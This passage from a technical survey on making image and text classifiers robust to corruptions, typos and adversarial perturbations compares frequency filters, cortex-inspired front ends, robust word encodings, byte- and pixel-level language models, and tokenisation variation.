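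On ImageNet, a low-pass filter raised accuracy on glass blur from 41.9% to 60.0% but lowered it on fog from 57.2% to 40.3%. A high-pass filter did the reverse, lowering accuracy on glass blur to 34.6% and raising it on fog to 64.6%. Fog and contrast changes mostly affect low frequencies, which are the only ones a low-pass filter keeps. Discarding a frequency band protects against corruptions in that band but makes the network depend more on the remaining bands.

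Frequency doesn't fully explain robustness to corruption, though. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise that matched fog's average strength at each frequency. The network became more robust to single low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies.

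AutoAugment avoided most of the trade-off. It improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation and had the best accuracy on clean images, even though Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast changes to keep the test fair.

The best cut-off for a filter probably also differs between networks. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies to which a network is most sensitive depend on its dataset, training method and architecture. They change these sensitivities by adding a term to the training loss rather than by filtering.

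### A front end modelled on the visual cortex

People recognise objects in blurred and noisy pictures far better than most networks do, so researchers have copied early stages of biological vision. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques et al., 2020) presented the best-known example, VOneNet. It replaces the first block of a network with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex (V1), where the cortex begins to process images.

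1. Apply 512 Gabor filters, each of which responds to stripes of a certain width and orientation in a small part of the image. Measurements of neurons in primates determine the range of widths, orientations and sizes.
2. Set negative outputs to zero in half of the channels, which represent "simple cells". In the other half ("complex cells"), combine the outputs a and b of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, as √((a² + b²)/2). The result depends little on the exact position of the stripes.
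3. Add Gaussian noise to each output, with a variance equal to the output itself, because V1 neurons vary in roughly this way when an animal sees the same image repeatedly.

Ordinary training then sets the weights of all later layers. The noise stays on both in training and in use.

Dapello and colleagues used ImageNet-C to compare the resulting version of ResNet-50 with an ordinary ResNet-50, a network adversarially trained at 4/255, and a network trained on both stylised images and noise chosen to confuse it. Each figure is the average accuracy over five severity levels.

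| Network | Gaussian noise | Glass blur | Pixelation | Fog | Contrast | Average of 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 29.6% | 26.1% | 47.0% | 43.6% | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| With the V1 front end | 34.6% | 35.7% | 63.3% | 30.1% | 28.5% | 40.1% |
| Adversarial training | 23.6% | 34.3% | 56.3% | 8.4% | 10.2% | 32.3% |
| Adversarial noise and stylised images | 61.6% | 38.6% | 58.9% | 54.9% | 49.3% | 52.6% |

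The front end raises average accuracy by only about one point. Like the low-pass filter, it improves accuracy on glass blur and pixelation but reduces it on fog and contrast.

Dapello and colleagues found much larger gains against attacks, but only when the perturbations were small. At 1/255, a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget, the network with the V1 front end kept 30.3% accuracy, compared with 0.8% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Their attack averaged gradients over ten draws of the noise at each of 64 steps. With 128 draws and a better step size, accuracy on a sample of 500 images was still 26.0%, so noisy gradients don't fully explain the gain. At 4/255, accuracy fell nearly to chance.

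NeurIPS's 2020 meta-review attributes most of this robustness to the noise. It also calls the network "marginally more robust to image distortions" and mentions reviewers' concerns about the tests. But noise alone has a smaller effect than noise combined with the Gabor filters. When Dapello and colleagues switched the noise off during the attack, much of the robustness remained, and they concluded that training with noise had taught the later layers to use more robust features.

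Removing the high-frequency Gabor filters makes the network more robust to blur but less robust to white-box attacks, according to the survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024). The survey also describes a later design that combines several V1 models, each suited to a particular attack or corruption.

In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) extended the approach to visual processing before the cortex. They removed the random noise from the V1 model for tests on Tiny ImageNet's smaller images.

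### Blurring, shapes and discrete tokens

A person sees sharply and in full colour only near the point where they are looking. *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (2023) introduced R-Blur, which imitates this by blurring an image and reducing its colour away from a chosen point. The paper reports that R-Blur was 12 to 25 points more accurate than an ordinary ResNet on perturbed images, and up to 15 points more accurate than the V1 front end under attack. Both the blurring and the loss of colour contributed.

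R-Blur also beat adversarial training by up to seven points on average on non-adversarial corruptions. Adversarial training is a weak baseline here, since it lowered ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C by more than six points in the tests of the V1 front end. The R-Blur paper adds that randomised smoothing can certify R-Blur's robustness, as it can for any classifier.

Other researchers change the training images so that the network learns a different representation, which means images don't have to be filtered when the network is in use. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks trained on ImageNet rely too much on texture. For example, such networks tend to classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. The team repainted training images in the styles of other pictures, which changes the textures but keeps the shapes. Hendrycks and Dietterich report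 that training ResNet-50 on both ordinary and stylised images lowered its mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7 to 69.3.

In 2021, Mao and colleagues proposed a learned form of rounding for vision transformers, which divide an image into small patches. An encoder matches each patch to the nearest entry in a learned list of patterns, and the transformer receives that entry's number alongside the pixel values. As with ordinary rounding, an attacker can look for patches close to the border between two entries. The transformer still receives the noisy pixels, so its robustness depends on how much it learns to rely on the entry numbers.

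### Measuring robustness to random perturbations

A single accuracy figure doesn't tell us how quickly a network gets worse as noise increases, or how often small changes cause large errors. A certificate covers every perturbation within its radius, which may be more than a user needs if no one is attacking the network. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, therefore allow a small share q of failures. A network is probabilistically robust if

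P(‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k‖x′ − x‖, given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − q,

where x and x′ are two inputs drawn at random from the distribution the network will meet. The number k plays the same part as the sensitivity L in the margin rule, except that the limit may fail for a share q of close pairs.

Ordinary sampling is a slow way to check this condition. If one pair in a million breaks the limit, a million samples will contain about one failure. Mangal and colleagues propose calculating regions that are guaranteed to contain every failure, then sampling mostly inside them and correcting for the uneven sampling. They hadn't tested the method when they published it. For photographs, the method also needs a good model of the input distribution, because two photographs drawn at random are almost never within a small distance of each other.

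Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, use a simpler measure that needs only the network's outputs. They add Gaussian noise to the test inputs many times and estimate a bound θ that the average error stays below with 95% probability. The noise's standard deviation is σ times the standard deviation of the input it is added to. A robustness curve plots θ, divided by the error without noise, against σ.

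They tested a small network on 1,000 MNIST digits. Their error measure is the Brier score, which compares the predicted probabilities with the correct answer and ranges from 0 to 1. Without noise, the score is 0.0137. With noise on every pixel, the fitted curve is

θ/0.0137 = 0.56 + 30.77 · exp(−exp(−4.54(σ − 0.399))).

The curve reaches 2 at σ = 0.153, where the bound on the error has doubled to about 0.027. For a pixel with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the 0 to 1 scale, this is noise of about 16 levels out of 255. At σ = 0.187, the bound is 2.8 times the original error, and the curve begins to rise much more steeply. Levene and Harris call this point the knee and suggest it as the practical limit for classifiers. The curve levels off at an error of about 0.43, close to the 0.45 of a network that gives every digit a probability of 10%.

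The knee's position depends on the fitted formula, which is least accurate at low noise. At σ = 0 the ratio should be 1, but the formula gives about 0.63. For a breast cancer dataset with noise on every input, the formula puts the knee at zero noise.

Levene and Harris also rank datasets by the shapes of their curves after rescaling them to the same height. This ranking can mislead because rescaling removes the size of the error. It puts a dataset on cancer deaths first and MNIST last, even though the error bound for cancer deaths doubles at σ = 0.055, compared with 0.153 for MNIST, and is nearly 18 times the original error at the knee of its curve.

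### Do front ends still add anything?

The gains from input transformations look small compared with those from better training and larger networks. The table compares several changes to ResNet-50. The figures for the V1 front end are calculated from Dapello and colleagues' accuracies and AlexNet's error rates.

| Change to ResNet-50 | mCE before | mCE after |
|---|---|---|
| Denoise the input | 76.7 | 82.1 |
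| Add the V1 front end | 77.1 | 75.4 |
| Even out local contrast | 76.7 | 74.5 |
| Add stylised training images | 76.7 | 69.3 |
| Use the larger ResNeXt-101 instead | 76.7 | 62.2 |

ResNeXt-101 also has a relative mCE of 80.1, compared with 105 for ResNet-50, so its advantage isn't just better clean accuracy.

A front end may help even less when training has already made the network more robust. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* reports that adding the V1 front end to an AlexNet trained on blurred images hardly changed the network's performance on filtered images or on tests of shape recognition.

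The V1 front end's resemblance to the brain may not matter much either, and its smoothing and noise may matter more. Dapello and colleagues found that networks whose activations better predicted the responses of V1 neurons were also more robust to weak attacks, with a correlation of 0.85 across 30 networks. But in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, an AlexNet with simple smoothing before each reduction in resolution was about as robust to attacks as one with the V1 front end, and both were more robust than the original AlexNet.

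AlexNet and ResNet-50 are much smaller than today's large pretrained vision models, so these comparisons don't show whether a front end would help such a model. The trends suggest it would help little, because large models learn from more varied images. A fair test would compare the same pretrained model with and without the front end, after the same amount of further training, and report results for fog and contrast separately from those for noise and blur.

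### Do gains against corruption predict gains against attacks?

Accuracy on corrupted images is a poor guide to robustness against adversarial attacks. In Dapello and colleagues' comparison, the ResNet-50 trained on adversarial noise and stylised images had by far the best average accuracy on ImageNet-C, but it was hardly more robust to white-box attacks than the ordinary network. Adversarial training improved accuracy under attack but lowered average accuracy on corruptions compared with the ordinary network.

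The relationship also varies with the dataset and the measure. On CIFAR-10-C, Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training raised average accuracy from 77.3% to 81.0% but gave a worse mean corruption error (mCE), at 108 compared with 100 for the ordinary network. The mCE averages ratios of error rates, so when the error rate on images with altered brightness rose from 5.1% to 13.0%, it counted as a factor of more than 2.5.

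A defence that fails against adversarial attacks can still help with ordinary image changes. Adversarial logit pairing trains a network to give similar scores to clean and adversarial versions of an image, and attackers soon defeated it. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested it on image sequences with slight changes between frames, such as small rotations or changes in brightness. On Tiny ImageNet, the defence made predictions change 41% less often.

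Frequency filters help against some corruptions but still leave many ways to attack the network. Yin and colleagues argue that removing high frequencies shouldn't stop attacks, because an ordinary network is sensitive to perturbations at nearly every frequency. This is consistent with attackers' success in breaking JPEG defences.

Re-representation can make a network much more robust to random noise but only slightly more robust to attacks, because random noise seldom points in the most harmful direction. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image lies at an L2 distance of 0.23 from a flat decision boundary. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per colour value pushes the image across the boundary only about 1% of the time, though the noise is typically 24 times as long as the perturbation an attacker needs.

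If a transformation raises accuracy under this noise from 90% to 99%, it removes nine out of ten errors, but the distance to the decision boundary grows only from 0.13 to 0.23. An attacker with the usual L2 budget of 0.5 succeeds in both cases.

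## Does the approach work for text?

Re-representing text can make a classifier provably robust to a fixed set of typos, but this lowers accuracy on clean text by about ten points. Giving a model bytes or pictures of words also helps against some spelling changes, but without a guarantee.

Words can't be changed by a small numerical amount, as a colour value can when it moves from 120 to 121. The attack budget for text is therefore a list of permitted edits, such as one typo per word or the replacement of words with synonyms. These edits can change the meaning of the text, and sometimes the correct answer, as when one wrong letter turns "coat" into "cost".

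### One typo, many tokens

For most language models, a tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and the model receives a number for each token instead of the letters. In byte-pair encoding, a common method, the vocabulary starts with single characters and grows by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a large collection of text, so common words usually end up as single tokens.

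Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, give a small example vocabulary that contains the 26 letters and the pieces "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution", so "revolution" is one token. Mistyping the first "o" as "p" gives "revplution", which the tokeniser has to split into re · v · p · l · ution. One wrong letter has replaced one token with five different ones, whereas deleting the whole word would have removed only one token.

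*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) measured this effect in five families of real tokenisers. Editing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, depending on the tokeniser, while deleting a word changed 1.0 to 1.7. The paper also tested nine models that judge how similar two sentences are. They kept 87% to 89% of their score on clean text when 10% of words were missing, but only 51% to 63% when 10% of characters were wrong. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because changing 10% of characters at random damages about 41% of five-letter words. But the tokeniser does matter, since models that shared one differed much less from each other under character noise.

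### Giving a word and its typos the same code

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) puts a transformation α in front of the classifier g, so the whole system is g(α(x)). The transformation replaces each word with a code, and words that typos can turn into one another may share a code.

The attacker can make one typo in each word by inserting, deleting or replacing a letter, or by swapping two neighbouring letters, but can't change the word's first or last character. For example, "The movie was miserable" can become "thae mvie wis misreable", one of 431,842,320 permitted versions.

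Suppose the vocabulary has only five words: "at", "aunt", "abet", "about" and "abrupt". Some typos could come from more than one of them:

- "aut" from "at" or "aunt"
- "aet" from "at" or "abet"
- "abot" from "abet" or "about"
- "abrut" from "about" or "abrupt"

When a typo could have come from more than one word, α gives it the code of the most common one, so "aut" gets the code of "at". Misspelling "aunt" as "aut" therefore changes its code unless "aunt" and "at" share one.

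| Grouping | Words whose code a typo can change | What the classifier can tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| A separate code for each word | aunt, abet, abrupt | All five words |
| One code for at, aunt and abet, another for about and abrupt | abet | The two groups |
| One code for all five | None | Nothing |

With two codes, a typo causes trouble only if someone types "abet" as, say, "abot", which gets the same code as "about". But the classifier can't tell "aunt" from "at". Jones and colleagues use the most common word in each group as its code, so the classifier receives "at" in place of "aunt".

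They call the two aims stability and fidelity. If ρ(w) is how often word w occurs and B(w) is the set of codes that w and its typos can receive, then

stability = −Σ ρ(w) · |B(w)|,

fidelity = −Σ ρ(w) · ‖v_w − μ_w‖².

Here v_w is a list with a 1 in the position for word w and zeros elsewhere, and μ_w is the average of these lists over the words in w's group, weighted by frequency. When two words share a code, the loss of fidelity is proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the first word's share of their combined uses. This is 0.5 for two equally common words but 0.18 if one is nine times as common as the other. Adding a rare word such as "abet" to a common word's group therefore reduces fidelity only slightly.

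The algorithm starts with every word in its own group. It repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger most improves

γ · fidelity + (1 − γ) · stability,

and stops when no merger helps. Jones and colleagues applied it to 100,000 common English words with γ = 0.3. They also tried the most stable grouping (γ = 0), which puts all words connected by a chain of shared typos into one group. As γ rose from 0 to 1, robust accuracy on movie reviews first improved and then fell.

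### Accuracy against every permitted typo

The number of ways α can encode a misspelled sentence is the product of the number of codes each word can take. If "abet" occurs once and can take two codes, and every other word can take only one, the sentence has two possible encodings, no matter how many typos are possible. Jones and colleagues could therefore run the classifier on every encoding and count a sentence as robust only if all the answers were correct. This gives the exact robust accuracy rather than an upper or lower bound.

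They used BERT, a pretrained language model, as the classifier and tested it on six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English language tests. The tasks include judging whether a film review is positive, whether two questions mean the same thing and whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives averages over the six tasks.

| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a limited search for harmful typos | Exact robust accuracy |
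|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | not computed |
| BERT trained on random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% | not computed |
| Spelling corrector, then BERT | 78.2% | 35.3% | not computed |
| Most stable grouping, then BERT | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Balanced grouping, then BERT | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The search tries only a tiny fraction of the permitted typos, so 35.3% is an upper limit on the spelling corrector's robust accuracy, and the balanced grouping's is at least 36 points higher. Robust accuracy varied widely around the average. It was 80.7% on film reviews but only 49.8% on one of the tasks about whether one sentence follows from another, which is no better than guessing because that task has two possible answers.

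A spelling corrector, like a purifier for images, tries to restore the original input. But it has to guess which word the writer meant, and an attacker can choose typos that make it guess wrong. A wrong guess can also be worse than no correction. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a Korean corrector turns a badly misspelled question about accounting information into a fluent question about information in general. Robust encodings avoid the guess because they map every word in a group to the same input.

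The comparison doesn't include an adversarially trained network. PGD doesn't work on BERT because different typos produce different numbers of tokens, which leaves no fixed list of numbers to adjust step by step. Jones and colleagues also cite earlier findings that adversarial training with black-box attacks adds little beyond training on random typos. The closest substitute is the network in the second row of the table, for which they added four randomly misspelled copies of each example to the training data.

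### Why grouping suits words better than pixels

Rounding pixel values also groups inputs, but a series of small changes can turn a photograph in any group into one in any other. The five words have the same problem, since shared typos link "at" to "abrupt" through "abet" and "about".

In a real vocabulary, most such chains must be short, because BERT still had 72.7% clean accuracy with the most stable grouping. Most strings of letters aren't words, so α can often switch codes at strings that aren't typos of any common word. Similarly, few pixels in scanned digits are between black and white. Jones and colleagues mention earlier work that computed exact robust accuracy for digits by rounding pixels, but the method did poorly on CIFAR-10.

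If the attacker may only rearrange the letters between the first and the last, the chains disappear. "Perturbation" can become "peabreuottin", but further rearranging never leads to a word with different letters. Every permitted version of a word therefore has the same code if the code consists of the first letter, the last letter and the sorted letters between them. With this grouping, clean and robust accuracy were both 81.4%. A search for harmful rearrangements reduced ordinary BERT's accuracy from 86.2% to 15.7%.

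Jones and colleagues write that their method extends easily to synonyms, but they don't test this. Chains could be a bigger problem with synonyms. For example, "hard" can mean "difficult" or "firm", so a fully stable grouping would give all three words the same code. The guarantee also covers only the listed edits, so it doesn't apply to a typo in a word's first letter or to two typos in one word.

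### Models that read bytes

A byte-level model receives the raw bytes of the text, one for each English letter, so "revplution" differs from "revolution" in only one of ten positions. But switching from tokens to bytes is invertible, so it doesn't remove the typo. Any gain in robustness has to come from what the network learns.

*ByT5* (Xue, Barua et al., 2021) reports that its byte-level models are significantly more robust to noise than comparable token-based models. *MANTa* (2022) qualifies this result by comparing ByT5 with the token-based T5 and a model that learns where to divide the bytes, after random edits to 5%, 10% or 15% of byte positions. All three did about equally well when only the test text was noisy. When the models were also fine-tuned on noisy text, the two byte-based models adapted, while T5 quickly got worse as the noise increased.

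*Word-Level Representation From Bytes For Language Modeling* (2022) also added noise to the training and test data. On a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, its byte-based model did better than a version of BERT under every type of noise. *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) tested a larger byte-level model against the token-based Llama 3 on standard classification tasks with five kinds of character noise, and reports that using bytes improves robustness.

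Tao and colleagues found an advantage for character-level input even without training on noisy text. They trained a character-level model and three token-based ones in the same way on clean sentence pairs. With 10% of characters wrong, the character-level model kept 70% of its clean score for sentence similarity, while the others kept 49% to 55%. The task differs from those in the MANTa tests, which may explain the different result. Each percentage is relative to that model's own clean score, so we can't tell from these figures which model was most accurate on noisy text.

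### Text as pictures

Some letters from different alphabets look almost the same, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a". Swapping them barely changes how a word looks, but the tokeniser receives different characters. A model that reads text as an image should be less affected.

*Language Modelling with Pixels* (2022) tested such a model, PIXEL, on deciding whether one sentence follows from another and on labelling parts of speech. The attacks included lookalike letters, shuffled letters and missing vowels. PIXEL was more robust than BERT to most of them, though the results come from a single run. On part-of-speech labelling, its advantage was clearest against lookalike letters.

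Later models also generate text. *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) draws each word as a separate fixed-size image. *MIXAR* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose accuracy fell more gradually than that of token-based models as more letters were replaced with lookalikes in two English tests, one of which involves predicting the last word of a passage.

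Rendering text as images protects less against a missing or extra letter, because the change shifts all the text that follows. For known lookalike characters, a table that replaces each one with the ordinary letter should work as well and would be much simpler. The attacker in these tests can only choose characters. An attacker who could change individual pixels would have the same options as against any image classifier.

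### Different tokens for the same text

A tokeniser normally splits a given text in one way, but its vocabulary allows many others. "Cat" could be one token, or c · at, or c · a · t. Feeding a model an unusual split tests how much the model depends on the representation, because the text itself doesn't change.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, ran this test on 20 mostly English benchmarks. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, used six tasks and 27 languages. The table shows what share of its usual score each model kept, on average.

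| Test | Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Gemma-3-12B | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Qwen3-8B | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2% | 59.0% |

Llama-3.1-8B lost about twice as much in the multilingual test, although the tasks also differed. Most of the gap remained when Ghosh and Jyothi used only splits with nearly the usual number of tokens, so longer inputs don't explain most of the loss.

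Splitting text into tokens in an unusual way can even improve accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B normally receives 1000000 as 100 · 000 · 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped digits from the right instead, as people do, its accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% without retraining.

Steger and colleagues trained a small Llama model on questions about the letters in words. After ordinary training, its accuracy was 94.0% when the questions were split into the usual tokens, about 64% when they were split randomly, and 6.1% with the worst splits a search could find. After training on many random splits of the same questions, its accuracy was 69.6% against the same search. People who can only type text can't choose its tokens, so this attack requires more access than adding typos does.

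The benefit was much smaller on general science questions. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on up to 30 copies of each English question.

| Training | Usual tokens | Random splits | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 78.3% | 71.8% | 8.5% |
| 30 copies, all with the usual tokens | 81.2% | 73.7% | 9.4% |
| 30 copies, split in varied ways | 81.8% | 74.8% | 8.6% |

Most of the gain came from repeating the questions. Varying the splits added only 1.1 points of accuracy on random splits, and the relative loss was no smaller than before fine-tuning. Steger and colleagues' model had much more room to improve because ordinary training had left it very sensitive to how the words were split.

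### Typos in current language models

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) simulated realistic typing mistakes, such as hitting a neighbouring key, in 12 languages. It tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. With about one typo for every ten words, the instruction-tuned models lost between 3.7% and 9.9% of their average score, depending on family and size. Larger Gemma models lost less than smaller ones, but Qwen models showed no such trend. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) used real typos from Wikipedia's edit history in six languages, and every model it tested was vulnerable to them.

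Typos lowered accuracy more on mathematical reasoning than on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. When Zhao and colleagues raised the rate to four typos for every ten words, the accuracy of instruction-tuned Gemma models on school mathematics fell from about 48% to 33%. Adding more worked examples to the prompt didn't reduce the drop.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests, didn't make models more robust to typos either. Yet Zheng and colleagues found that models can write coherent answers to text split into tokens in an unusual way because of instruction tuning. Being able to handle unfamiliar tokens is evidently not enough to handle typos, perhaps because a typo also removes information about which word the writer meant.

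Language models repair some typos internally. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) identified activations that respond strongly to misspelled input. Its results suggest that early and late layers use nearby text to repair a typo, while middle layers use the wider context.

Lee and Lee use activations to detect typos in Korean text. Korean writing combines letters into syllable blocks, so a typo can change a block into another valid one or break it apart. Typos in a quarter of the syllables lowered four models' accuracy on exam questions by up to 10 points. A linear classifier trained on the activations for some kinds of typo also detected a kind absent from its training data. On average, it scored a misspelled question above a clean one 90.5% to 94.3% of the time, depending on the model. When the system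 detects a typo, it prompts the model to reason step by step, which recovers some accuracy but doesn't change how the input is represented.

Training on noisy text changes the representation itself. Tao and colleagues trained two copies of BERT to compare sentences, one of them partly on misspelled text. With 10% of characters wrong, that copy kept 59% of its clean score, while the other kept 52%. It was slightly less accurate on clean text. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on noisy text, which raised its accuracy at classifying news stories by 13% at a noise rate of 30%, with no loss on clean text. These tests used random noise, so they don't measure how the models would do if an attacker chose the typos.
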